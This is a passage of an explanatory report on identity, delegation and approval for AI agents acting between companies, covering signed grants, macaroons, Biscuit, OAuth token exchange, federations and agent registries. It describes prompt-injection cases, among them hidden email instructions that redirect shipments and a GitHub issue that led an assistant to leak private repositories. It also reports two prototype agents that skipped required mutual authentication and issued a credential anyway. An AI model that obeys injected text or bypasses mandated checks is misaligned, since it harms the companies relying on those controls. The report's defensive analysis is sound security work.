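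False information can enter through the private attributes. As Gopalakrishna explains, this kind of proof concerns the value the prover committed to, which may differ from the one in the company's records. If somebody gave Alder's agent a false freight limit of €60,000, the agent could produce a valid proof for a €50,000 booking. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving software next to the database, so that the agent never handles the value, and have the database sign the commitment. A second remedy is to use a TEE that attests which program read the value, and to tie that attestation to the proof. Gopalakrishna implemented this second remedy but tested it only with a mock attestation authority.

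The proof also doesn't show that the software carried out the approved request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave this as an open problem that requires evidence from the moment of execution. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes a verifiable record that covers both the rules for an action and the events that followed. For the record to be complete, only the component that carries out actions may hold the necessary credentials. This restriction matters for the other methods too, because an agent that knew the officer's password for Birch's website could order laptops there without presenting any evidence.

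### A person's approval at the moment of execution

For a €169,000 order, Alder may also want the officer to approve the final action. Such approvals are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found them in 15 production systems. But clicking "approve" doesn't guarantee that the approved action is the one that runs. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten software frameworks for running agents. In four of the eight cases where they could test this, something could change the action after approval. None of the frameworks appeared to produce an approval record that an outsider could verify.

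Their solution resembles the European rules for online payments, under which an approval code is valid for only one amount and one payee. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends its proposed order to a gateway that it can't control. The gateway stores the order in a standard form and hashes it.
2. The gateway's own code writes the text that the officer sees on a phone, including the supplier, quantity and price. The agent's explanation appears separately, with a label saying that it may be false.
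3. If the officer approves, the phone signs the hash together with an identifier and a nonce.
4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the stored order. If the agent has since submitted different details, the gateway refuses.

The gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to process a proposed action and 3.4 to verify an approval, excluding network delays and the person's decision.

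*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual's draft at the IETF, adds that a refused attempt must not use up the approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could destroy the officer's approval for 200 laptops by submitting an order for 201 and having it refused. It could keep doing this to wear the officer down with repeated requests for approval.

Reece also forbids blind retries. If the connection fails after the gateway sends the order, Alder must find out whether Birch received it before trying again, or it might buy 400 laptops with one approval. If the agent can use the officer's credentials, no record can prove that the officer made the decision.

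### What the officer saw and understood

A valid signature shows which text the approval covered. Reece treats whether the phone displayed that text and whether the officer understood it as separate questions. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the phone's signing component doesn't display what it signs, so the officer has to trust that the page from the gateway matches the signed text.

Who writes that page makes a large difference. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models decide whether to approve actions. In one test, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in a stranger. All 15 models approved when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they read the gateway's. Across all the attacks, the refusal rate rose from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text.

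Hossain and colleagues tested people. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
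| The exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, organised around a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw the exact details still approved 43% of the unsafe requests. Many of those requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps, which the details didn't show. Only 20 people used each display, so the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance. An officer at work would also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might stop reading carefully.

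For the Arm laptops that Alder's sales team couldn't use, an accurate display might read "Buy 200 laptops from Birch for €128,000". A more helpful one would add that the laptops have Arm processors and that Alder has never bought this model. But an officer who didn't know which processors the quotation program needs might still approve the order, and the signature would be just as valid.

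## Identifying agents and passing authority between them

A signed approval for 200 laptops is of little use to Birch unless it knows that the agent presenting it works for Alder. The agent needs an identity that others can check and a record of who gave it authority and how much. Alder has to set up both within its own systems before it can offer them to other companies.

### One program, forty running copies

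Suppose Alder runs forty copies of its purchasing agent at once, each on a different job. They share one container hash, but each is a separate workload and needs its own identity.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a workload that calls a language model, so that companies can reuse the identity systems they already have. They recommend identifiers from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a working group of the IETF. Each identifier is an address that is unique within a trust domain, the set of systems whose identities one authority issues. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which many companies already use, has a compatible format. The agent that buys laptops for the sales team might be:

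`spiffe://alder.example/purchasing/17`

Alder couldn't tell the forty copies apart in its logs if they all shared the name `/purchasing`. If every job received a new name instead, Birch would recognise the company but not an agent it had dealt with last month. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task.

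### Credentials that last an hour

Any program can send Birch a name, so the agent needs a credential to back it up. SPIFFE can issue one without giving the agent a password to start with:

1. The agent starts and asks an identity service on the same machine for a credential.
2. The service examines the agent from outside. It might check which container the agent came from and which machine it is running on.
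3. If the results match Alder's entry for the purchasing agent, Alder's issuing authority signs a certificate for the agent's name and a new public key, valid for, say, one hour.
4. The service replaces the certificate and the key before they expire.

Kasselman and colleagues allow these checks to include a report from a TEE. Alder could then deny a credential to any copy with an unapproved system prompt. Birch wouldn't have to appraise the report, but it would have to trust Alder's issuing authority to have done so.

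Many companies give their agents an API key instead of a short-lived credential. An API key is a fixed secret string that lets anyone who presents it use a service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, warns that these keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies a credential that expires after an hour, along with its private key, at a random moment in that hour can use them for half an hour on average, whereas a stolen API key may work for years.

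### Proving possession of the key

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. If someone copies one from a log, the recipient can't distinguish the thief from the agent. Proof of possession prevents this by requiring a signature made with a private key that never leaves the sender's machine.

When two computers open an encrypted connection using mutual TLS, each presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. But large companies often end the connection at a gateway, which opens a new one to the ordering system behind it. Birch's ordering system would then receive the gateway's identity instead of the agent's.

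The agent can avoid this problem by signing the message itself. WIMSE is developing two ways to do so:

- The agent attaches a short-lived proof token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. Birch rejects the token if it has seen the number before.
- The agent signs parts of the web request, including a hash of its content, so a gateway can't change 20 laptops to 200.

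The agent has to choose carefully which parts of a request to sign. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the standard field for the request's target covers the path, such as `/orders`, but not the host name. If the agent signed only the path and the content, an attacker could forward Birch's order to another vendor that used the same path.

### The status of the drafts and of NIST's tenets

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues reached version 03 on 6 July 2026, the last under its original name, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. The WIMSE working group then adopted it, and it continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. By adopting the document, the group agreed to develop it but did not approve it, and can still change any part of it.

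Most of the other Internet-Drafts on agents are individual submissions, which are proposals rather than standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. If a supplier says its product supports one, Alder should ask which version.

Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, and that much of the discussion concerned problems the standards community has worked on for decades.

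NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October 2026. The tenets appeared in a blog post, so they are advice and not a formal NIST standard. They follow *Back to the Future*, the first post in the same series, which criticises five habits:

- People share their own passwords and other credentials with agents.
- Companies give agents fixed keys and long-lived tokens.
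- Companies grant agents broader access than their tasks require.
- Agents run under an employee's account, so the logs can't separate the employee's actions from the agent's.
- Agents ask for approval so often that people click "allow" without reading.

NIST (2026) has also finalised more formal guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. The project behind the blog posts mainly helps companies to manage their own agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. Alder's agent may fall into this category for Birch.

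### Recording that an agent acts for a user

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. The officer signs in to Alder's authorisation server and approves the agent's request. The agent then authenticates with its own credential and receives an access token, which it presents to the service it calls. In the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the token's `sub` field names the officer and its `client_id` field names the agent.

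The basic OAuth permission, called a scope, is a short label such as `freight`, with no standard place for an amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the agent request a more exact permission, such as freight payments of up to €6,000.

In token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, an agent submits a token for the officer and one for itself, and the server returns a token that names both. The `act` field identifies the agent as the party acting for the officer. Without that field, the token would name only the officer, and the service couldn't detect that an agent was involved.

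If Alder's agent brings in Cedar's agent, another exchange can put one `act` field inside another. In simplified form, the result is:

```
iss    login.alder.example                     issued and signed by
sub    officer@alder.example                   acting for
aud    payments.bank.example                   intended recipient
act    spiffe://cedar.example/freight          acting now
  act  spiffe://alder.example/purchasing/17    acted earlier
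```

The token has only one signature, from the server that issued it, even though it appears to contain the whole chain. Nothing in the token proves that Alder's agent agreed to involve Cedar's, or that Cedar's agent received no more authority than Alder's agent had, so the recipient has to trust the server on both points. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors are included for information only, and recipients should base access decisions on the current actor.

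The problem grows when a second company's server is involved. In another proposal that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, an agent gets a signed grant from its own company's server and exchanges it for an access token at the other company's server. If Cedar's server issued the final token and wrote €5,000 where Alder's grant had €4,000, the bank couldn't detect the change from the token alone. Reece notes that token exchange also gives outsiders no way to verify that the user named at the end of the chain is the one who started it.

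Transaction tokens address a narrower problem inside one company. Birch's ordering system may consist of separate programs for stock, credit and delivery. If they pass around the access token from Alder's agent, a thief who finds it in one program's logs could place another order. Birch can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token that is tied to this order and amount and doesn't work as an access token.

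### A €5,000 request under a €4,000 grant

Suppose Alder grants its agent €6,000 for freight. The agent asks Cedar's agent to arrange delivery and grants it €4,000 of that. Cedar's agent then asks Alder's bank to pay a haulier €5,000.

The bank can refuse without contacting Alder if every grant has its own signature and names the key of the party that receives it:

| Record | Signed with the key of | Names the key of | Amount |
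|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | Alder | Alder's agent | Up to €6,000 for freight |
| Second grant | Alder's agent | Cedar's agent | Up to €4,000 for freight |
| Request | Cedar's agent | | €5,000 to a haulier |

1. The bank checks the first grant with Alder's public key, which it already has because Alder is its customer.
2. It takes the key of Alder's agent from the first grant and uses it to check the second. It also confirms that €4,000 is no more than €6,000.
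3. It takes the key of Cedar's agent from the second grant and uses it to check the request. It compares €5,000 with €4,000 and refuses.

Cedar's agent can't change the second grant to €5,000, because the signature would no longer match. It also can't rely on the first grant alone, because that grant names a different agent's key. If an attacker took control of Alder's agent and had it grant €7,000, the comparison in the second step would fail.

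Proposals for a delegation-chain claim would put a list of this kind inside a token. The list has to include the limits and a signature for each grant, because a list of names under a single signature would have the same weakness as nested `act` fields. A full chain also shows the bank every intermediary, and Alder may prefer to keep them private.

Attenuation, the rule that each grant may only narrow authority, doesn't limit total spending. To do that, the bank needs to keep running totals, as Alder's own order checker does, and count each payment against every grant above it in the chain. Otherwise, Alder's agent could grant €4,000 to Cedar's agent and €4,000 to another freight company's agent, and together they could spend €8,000. Running totals work here because one bank handles all the payments. If Alder's agents could commit money with several hauliers that checked tokens independently,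 none of the hauliers would know the total.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

Google researchers introduced macaroons in 2014 as tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a kind of hash that nobody can compute without a key. Starting from a secret K, the freight grants would look like this:

- s<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(K, token number)
- s<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>0</sub>, "freight only, at most €6,000")
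- s<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>1</sub>, "at most €4,000")

Alder's agent holds s<sub>1</sub>. It adds the lower limit, computes s<sub>2</sub>, and gives Cedar's agent s<sub>2</sub> and the list of conditions but not s<sub>1</sub>. Cedar's agent can add more conditions in the same way. It can't remove the €4,000 limit, because that would require working backwards from s<sub>2</sub> to s<sub>1</sub>. Adding "at most €7,000" wouldn't raise the limit, since a request has to meet every condition.

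To check the €5,000 request, the bank recomputes the sequence from K, confirms that it ends in s<sub>2</sub>, and tests each condition. The request is within the €6,000 limit but exceeds the €4,000 one, so it fails. But anyone who can check a macaroon can also create one with any limits, because both tasks require K. Macaroons therefore suit a bank that issues them to Alder and later checks them itself, but Alder could hardly share K with every company its agents deal with.

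Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public keys. Alder signs the first block of conditions and includes the public half of a new, single-use key pair. The private half is sent with the token. Alder's agent uses that private key to sign a second block containing the €4,000 limit, then passes on the token with another new private key in place of the old one. Cedar's agent can't remove the second block without the key that signed it. Anyone with Alder's public key can check the whole token but can't use that key to create one.

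Because the keys are single-use, a Biscuit doesn't normally show who added each limit. It is also a bearer token unless somebody adds a condition requiring the sender to prove it holds a particular key. Alder's agent should therefore include the public key of Cedar's agent in the second block.

The four designs require different things from the three parties:

| Design | What Alder's agent needs to grant €4,000 | What Cedar's agent holds | What the bank needs to refuse €5,000 |
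|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` fields | A connection to Alder's server | A token from the server with a €4,000 limit | The server's public key, and trust that the server set the right limit |
| Signed chain | Its own private key and the first grant | Both grants and its own private key | Alder's public key |
| Macaroon | s<sub>1</sub> and the conditions so far | s<sub>2</sub> and all the conditions | The secret K |
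| Biscuit | The token and its single-use private key | The narrowed token and a new single-use private key | Alder's public key |

With any of them, the bank also needs the running totals.

### The confused deputy

Limiting the actions an agent may take doesn't limit whose property it may act on. Suppose Cedar lets Alder's agent change the delivery addresses of Alder's shipments. The officer is responsible for the sales team's laptops but not for a shipment of the research department's prototypes. A hidden instruction in an email tells the agent to redirect the prototypes. If Cedar checks only whether the agent may change addresses, it will accept the request.

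Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from the programmer Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that could write to a protected directory. A user tricked the compiler into overwriting the billing records stored there.

Cedar should accept the request only if the agent is allowed to change delivery addresses and the officer is allowed to change the address of this shipment.

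The agent could simply use the officer's account, which would limit it to what the officer can do. Reece calls such an agent an over-privileged deputy, because an attacker who hijacks it gains everything the officer is entitled to. If the officer may spend €50,000 on freight, the attacker can spend that much too, even if the task needs only €6,000.

Kalyanasundaram (2026) describes a real demonstration of this danger. In May 2025, security researchers planted instructions in an issue, a public comment thread on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI assistant read them and leaked data from the user's private repositories. A token that limited the assistant to the public repository would have stopped the leak, but checking the user's entitlement would not, because the user was entitled to read the private repositories.

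To check what the officer is entitled to do, Cedar needs information that is usually in Alder's staff directory. Alder could give Cedar a list of who controls each shipment, or include the shipment numbers in the officer's signed grant. The grant is easier to keep up to date because Alder writes a new one for each job.

### Ten requirements for passing authority between companies

Reece's draft, last revised on 31 August 2026, sets out what a delegation system would need in order to work between organisations. It deliberately doesn't propose a solution, and it judges broad classes of mechanism rather than particular designs. Applied to the four mechanisms that already exist, its requirements give roughly these results:

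| Requirement | SPIFFE and WIMSE credentials | OAuth token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Authority can pass through several hops, and the relying party can verify that none widened it | No | Only the issuer can verify it | Only with the secret key | Yes |
| R2. A relying party can verify authority from another organisation without an agreement specific to that interaction | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
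| R3. The relying party can decide without calling the originating organisation | Yes | With signed tokens | Only with the secret key | Yes |
| R4. The sender proves that it holds the right key | In most formats | With an extension | With an added condition | With an added condition |
| R5. The relying party can verify that no intermediary changed the person the agent acts for | No | Partly | Only with the secret key | If the first block names the person |
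| R6. An action needs both the agent's authority and the person's entitlement | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| R7. The relying party can verify revocations offline and knows how old its information is | Expiry instead | Expiry or a call to the issuer | Expiry instead | Partly |
| R8. Each party keeps a record that reveals tampering, and the records fit together | No | No | No | No |
| R9. The system works with identity and messaging formats already in use | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
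| R10. A grant can require a person's approval of a specific action, and no intermediary can remove that requirement | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The "partly" ratings for R2 all arise because Birch can use a public key to check Alder's signature only after obtaining the key and making sure that it belongs to Alder.

R3 matters because calling Alder's server for every request would add delay, prevent Cedar from accepting bookings while that server was down, and let Alder see when and where the agent used its authority. OAuth, macaroons and Biscuit can all convey the officer's identity for R6, but the relying party still has to find out what the officer is entitled to.

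Alder could meet more of the requirements by combining mechanisms. A Biscuit that names the officer and is valid only with a particular agent's SPIFFE key would satisfy R1, R3, R4 and R5. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism provides the full set.

The developers of two approval systems, the EMILIA Protocol and OASNT, have reported how far their systems meet R10. Both systems tie each approval to one exact action and accept it only once, but neither yet carries the approval requirement along the delegation chain. OASNT keeps the requirement in the relying party's own settings, so if Cedar's agent took Alder's authority to a haulier that hadn't configured those settings, the haulier wouldn't know to ask for the officer's approval. Macaroons and Biscuit can include a condition that only an approver's signed statement satisfies, but the designer would have to add rules limiting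 the statement to one action and one use. Reece also reports an implementation that covers all ten requirements, but leaves the details to later documents.

For now, Alder can avoid the second hop by having its agent ask the bank to issue a separate authorisation directly to Cedar's agent, capped at €4,000 and deducted from the €6,000. Alder's agent would have to contact the bank each time it hired a freight company, but the bank could enforce a limit it had set itself and would have no chain of authorisations to check.

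## Establishing trust between organisations

In the freight example, Alder's bank could check every grant because it already had Alder's public key. Birch first has to obtain that key and confirm that it is Alder's. Birch also has to decide what Alder's agents may do.

How Birch can go about this depends on which rules it shares with Alder. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Alder can trust its own forty purchasing agents because it deployed them.
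- Under federated governance, several organisations follow common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a marketplace. Alder and Birch are in this situation if their supply contract covers their agents.
- In an open environment, the two sides share no rules. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any agent they meet there may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

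A company can move from one situation to another without noticing. If Birch built its ordering service for human buyers and a customer starts using an agent, Birch is now dealing with an agent it doesn't govern. Full negotiation between two companies' agents is still rare. Reid and colleagues mention the software company Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people still represent the suppliers.

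### Two companies exchange keys

The simplest arrangement needs no third party. Suppose Alder and Birch have just signed a supply contract:

1. Alder emails Birch the public key of its issuing authority.
2. An employee at Birch calls Alder on the number in the contract and asks for the key's hash. If an attacker replaced the key in the email, the hashes won't match.
3. Birch stores the key and accepts it only for names that begin with `spiffe://alder.example/`. Without this restriction, Alder's authority could issue a certificate in Cedar's name and Birch would accept it.
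4. Birch decides what agents with those names may do, such as request quotes and place orders of up to €180,000.
5. The companies agree how to replace the key. Alder could sign each new key with the old one, for example.
6. They repeat the process for Birch's key, because Alder's agent must also be able to recognise the real Birch.

Pairwise agreements work well for two companies but become laborious for many. If 50 companies all deal with one another, they need 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 agreements. In a federation with a common authority, they need only 50 enrolments. A 51st company would have to make 50 more agreements without the federation, but would enrol only once with it.

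These figures overstate the saving, because few companies deal with all the others. If each of the 50 had six partners, they would need 150 agreements. A company that buys from the same two laptop vendors every year has little reason to join a federation.

### Both companies join a federation

*OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to build a federation around a trust anchor, a third party that issues signed statements about its members. Every member has the anchor's public key. The specification isn't about agents in particular, but it works with any protocol, including OAuth, which Alder already uses to give its agents access tokens.

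Suppose Alder and Birch have joined a federation for the office-equipment trade. Alder's agent presents a token issued by `login.alder.example`, a server that Birch has never dealt with. Birch builds a trust chain from that server to the anchor:

1. Birch downloads the login server's description of itself. The server signed this description, so it proves little yet, but it names Alder as the organisation above the server.
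2. Birch downloads Alder's description of itself, which names the federation as the authority above Alder. It also gives the address where Alder publishes statements about its servers. There Birch finds Alder's signed statement about the login server, which contains the server's public key.
3. Birch obtains the federation's signed statement about Alder, which contains Alder's public key.
4. Birch checks the signatures from the top down. It uses the anchor's key to check the statement about Alder, Alder's key to check the statement about the server, and the server's key to check the server's description of itself.
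5. Birch applies any rules in the statements to the server's description, reads from the result which key the server uses to sign tokens, and checks the agent's token with it.

Each statement has an expiry time, after which Birch must reject it. The login server can attach the whole chain to the token so that Birch doesn't have to download it.

The rules in step 5 are called a metadata policy. They govern the settings that a member publishes about itself, and each level of the chain can add its own. Here is how two of them might combine for Alder's login server:

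| Setting | Federation's rule | Alder's rule | Combined rule | What the server published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How agents may log in | `subset_of`: signed token, certificate | `subset_of`: signed token | `subset_of`: signed token | Signed token, password | Signed token |
| Contact addresses | `add`: federation help desk | `add`: Alder's security team | `add`: both | Server's administrator | All three |

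Combining the `subset_of` rules keeps only the values that appear in both lists, so Alder can tighten the federation's rule but not loosen it. If Alder had added passwords to its own list, the combined rule would still exclude them. Some conflicts invalidate the whole chain. The `one_of` rule, for example, requires a setting to have one of the listed values. If the federation's list and Alder's shared no values, Birch would have to reject the chain.

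The result describes how the login server is supposed to behave. Hedberg and colleagues leave it to the server to comply, so Birch wouldn't know if the server still let Alder's agents log in with passwords.

The specification also explicitly defines "trust" to mean only that two parties belong to the same federation. Confidence based on past performance or security certification is largely outside its scope. Birch learns that the token came from a member's server, but not whether that member pays its bills.

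A federation also concentrates power. Its operator can cut Alder off from all members at once, and anyone who stole the anchor's private key could enrol impostors whom every member would accept. Birch still needs a secure way to get the anchor's public key, which the specification does not define, but it has to get the key only once.

### Agents carry their own credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates without asking an authority. It points to a document that lists the owner's public keys. This document is often stored on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations maintain together. A verifiable credential is a third party's signed statement about the owner of an identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has published standards for both.

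Alder and Birch could use them as follows:

1. Alder's agent creates an identifier and a key pair, and records the public key on the ledger.
2. Alder's credential issuer, which has its own identifier on the ledger, signs a credential stating that the agent buys office equipment for Alder.
3. The agent contacts Birch, which sends it a nonce. The agent replies with the credential and signs the reply with its own key.
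4. Birch looks up both identifiers on the ledger and checks the issuer's signature on the credential and the agent's signature on the reply.
5. Birch decides whether it trusts this issuer to make this claim.
6. Birch's agent proves its own identity to Alder's agent in the same way.

The agent can replace its key by updating the ledger, without asking for a new credential. The ledger doesn't need to contain the agent's name or role, because the agent keeps its credentials and shows them only to the parties it chooses.

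Step 5 is the weak point because anyone can create an identifier, call it "Alder's credential issuer" and sign valid credentials with it. Birch therefore still needs a reason to believe that the issuer's identifier belongs to Alder, just as it did for Alder's key.

The identifiers also come in several kinds that don't work together. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, Saavedra Martinez (2026) points out that they rely on different trust anchors and rules, and that credentials come in several incompatible formats. Alder and Birch would have to choose identifiers and credential formats that both can read.

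### A prototype that left the procedure to language models

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, November 2025) describes a working prototype of this arrangement. The prototype had two security domains, each representing a company. In each domain, one agent issued credentials and another applied for one. The two applicants then authenticated each other across the two domains using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. The public keys were on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia.

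Ordinary code created and checked the signatures, while OpenAI language models chose each step and passed the credentials along, following instructions in their system prompts. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues adopted this design because a model can interpret claims written in natural language and adapt the procedure to the situation.

Each model was tested 100 times on the credential procedure within each domain and 10 times on the procedure between domains. With GPT-4.1, the agents almost always succeeded between domains and in one of the two internal procedures, but they often failed in the other, although the prompts were nearly the same.

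Some agents forgot data they had received and asked for it again, and others waited indefinitely instead of continuing. In several cases, the model left out a field or misspelled an attribute while passing on a credential, so the signature no longer matched.

These failures caused delays but didn't give anyone unauthorised access. In a more serious run, one agent failed to authenticate itself during a credential request. The two agents agreed that it was enough for only one of them to authenticate, and they issued the credential, although their system prompts required both to do so.

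This happened once in more than 800 runs of the credential procedure, without anyone trying to cause it. An attacker could try repeatedly and argue that a check was unnecessary. If an impostor obtained a credential from Alder's issuer this way, Birch would find the signature valid and couldn't tell that the issuer had skipped a step.

Letting the models run the procedure also made it slow. Looking up identifiers and running the code took less than 1% of the total time, and most of the rest was spent on calls to the models. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code pass the credentials along. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to disclose, and interpret claims written in natural language. Interpreting these claims requires care, because a signed credential can contain a prompt injection just as a web page can.

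### Looking agents up

The arrangements so far assume the two agents have already found each other. If Alder's agent is looking for a new supplier, it could read companies' agent cards, which A2A uses to describe what an agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. A company can sign its card, but the signature adds little if the key is published on the same website as the card, because an attacker who takes over the site can replace both.

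A registry collects such descriptions in one place. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, propose an index called NANDA for a future internet with billions of agents. Suppose it lists Birch's sales agent as `@birch:sales`:

1. Alder's agent asks the index for that name.
2. The index returns a signed record of at most 120 bytes, containing little more than the addresses of a longer description.
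3. Alder's agent downloads the longer description, called AgentFacts. It lists the agent's current addresses and its capabilities, with signed credentials to support them.
4. Alder's agent checks who signed each claim, and then has Birch's agent prove that it holds the right key.

The index stays small because Birch can change its agent's addresses or capabilities without updating the index. Large companies can also run their own registries and have the index point to them.

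Look-ups can reveal a company's plans. If Alder's agent looks up three laptop vendors in one afternoon, whoever runs the registry could guess that Alder is about to buy laptops. Raskar and colleagues propose hosting a second copy of each description with a third party, so that neither Birch nor whoever runs the registry can tell who is asking. They expect this to add 30 to 60 milliseconds, and they describe this part of the design as only partly specified.

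In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) propose requiring registries to authenticate everyone who adds or changes an entry. They still advise agents to treat what they find in a registry as untrusted until the agents have authenticated the other party.

The text of an entry can itself be dangerous. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers hid instructions in the descriptions of agents' tools, and the attacks were highly effective. Alder should therefore use ordinary code to extract the address and key from an entry, and treat the rest as data that might contain hidden instructions.

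### How the four arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Set-up effort | Who can admit or exclude members | Behaviour with strangers | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct key exchange | One agreement for each pair of companies | Each company decides for itself | Rejects them | Only the two companies need to know |
| Federation | One enrolment for each company, and someone to run the anchor | The operator, though Birch can still refuse a member | Accepts a stranger's credentials if it is a member | The operator knows the members and may see who checks whom |
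| Decentralised identifiers | An identifier and credentials for each agent, and a shared ledger | Nobody controls who creates identifiers; each company chooses which issuers to trust | Can check a stranger's key, but needs an issuer it trusts | Agents choose what to disclose, but partners can compare notes on an agent that always uses the same identifier |
| Registry or agent card | One entry or card for each agent | The registry's operator; anyone can publish a card on their own site | Finds strangers but doesn't vouch for them | Entries are often public, and look-ups can reveal a company's plans |

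Companies can combine these arrangements. Alder's agent could find a vendor in a registry, use a federation to confirm that the vendor is a member, and ask for a verifiable credential that proves something the federation doesn't check.

### Which real company holds the key

Suppose an agent from `elm-supplies.example` tries to buy 200 laptops on credit. Birch has never heard of Elm. The agent's signatures and the website's certificate are valid.

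So far, Birch knows only that the agent holds a certain key and that someone controls a certain domain. Raskar and colleagues note that a website's certificate proves only ownership of the domain. A fraudster could register a similar name, such as `elm-supplies-eu.example`, and pass the same checks. Birch also needs to know which company is behind the key, so that it can pursue that company over an unpaid invoice or take it to court.

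A legal entity identifier (LEI) helps with this. It is a 20-character code that refers to one registered organisation, and a public database lists the organisation's official name and address. But anyone can copy Elm's code from the database and paste it into an agent card. Birch therefore needs a credential that links the agent's key to the code, signed by an issuer that has checked that the applicant represents Elm. The foundation that oversees LEIs has developed such a credential, the verifiable LEI.

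The credential would show that Elm exists and that the agent belongs to it, but not that Elm can pay or that it tests its agents. Birch needs an accreditation for that, which is a statement from a recognised body that Elm meets a particular standard.

OpenID Federation has a format for accreditations, called trust marks. Hedberg and colleagues compare them to vehicle inspections, where a government sets the requirements and private garages carry out the tests. If a trade body had a standard for purchasing agents, Birch would check Elm's trust mark in four steps:

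1. It builds a trust chain for the company that issued the mark.
2. It checks that the federation's anchor lists this company as an accepted issuer of this kind of mark.
3. If the trade body owns the standard and has authorised the issuer to test against it, Birch also checks the trade body's signed authorisation.
4. It checks the signature on the mark, the name of the member it applies to, and its expiry date.

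Birch also has to read the federation's rules, because not every mark involves an independent test. A federation may let members sign their own marks or let anyone issue certain kinds. A mark may have no expiry date, so Birch may need to ask the issuer whether an old one is still valid.

Someone still has to decide which issuers to trust, a question Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open. They suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which provides a legal framework for listing trusted issuers of credentials for people and organisations.

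Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that helped make encrypted websites almost universal. However, Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain. An equivalent for agents would help Birch obtain Elm's key but wouldn't verify which company Elm is.

### What the contract has to settle

Even when Alder and Birch can verify each other's signatures, they may disagree about what they have signed. Reid and colleagues warn that a standard message format doesn't prevent this, because two companies can use the same field to mean different things:

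| Term in a message | What Alder might mean | What Birch might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to order | The agent can commit Alder to a purchase | The agent can submit an order for a person to confirm |
| Delivery by 28 February | The laptops arrive by then | The laptops leave the warehouse by then |
| Approved | Finance has accepted the supplier | The bank has reserved the money |

A contract or a federation's rules should define these terms. Reid and colleagues also suggest that each agent send a structured summary of the terms before committing, so that people or software can compare the two. If Alder's summary gave 28 February as the arrival date and Birch's gave it as the dispatch date, the companies would discover the mismatch before the purchase.

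The companies also have to agree what evidence each will accept. King and colleagues expect every trust domain to set out its trust anchors, the types of credential it accepts and how much assurance they must provide, procedures for issuing, replacing and withdrawing credentials, and audit requirements. If Birch wants proof of what Alder's agent is running, the contract might require a TEE report no more than sixty seconds old, from a server in an outside data centre, with reference values from a named auditor. Without such terms, Alder might send a valid report that Birch cannot interpret.

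The contract's liability terms need to be equally precise. If someone hijacks Alder's agent and it orders 200 laptops within its signed limits, the signatures show whose agent placed the order but not who should bear the loss. The contract could make Alder responsible for any order within the limits, as long as Birch has done the agreed checks. It could also give Alder 24 hours to cancel, during which Birch wouldn't start configuring the laptops. Reid and colleagues recommend such waiting periods because neither company can reverse a completed transaction alone. They also recommend naming an arbitrator in advance, since each side may otherwise insist its own agent acted correctly.

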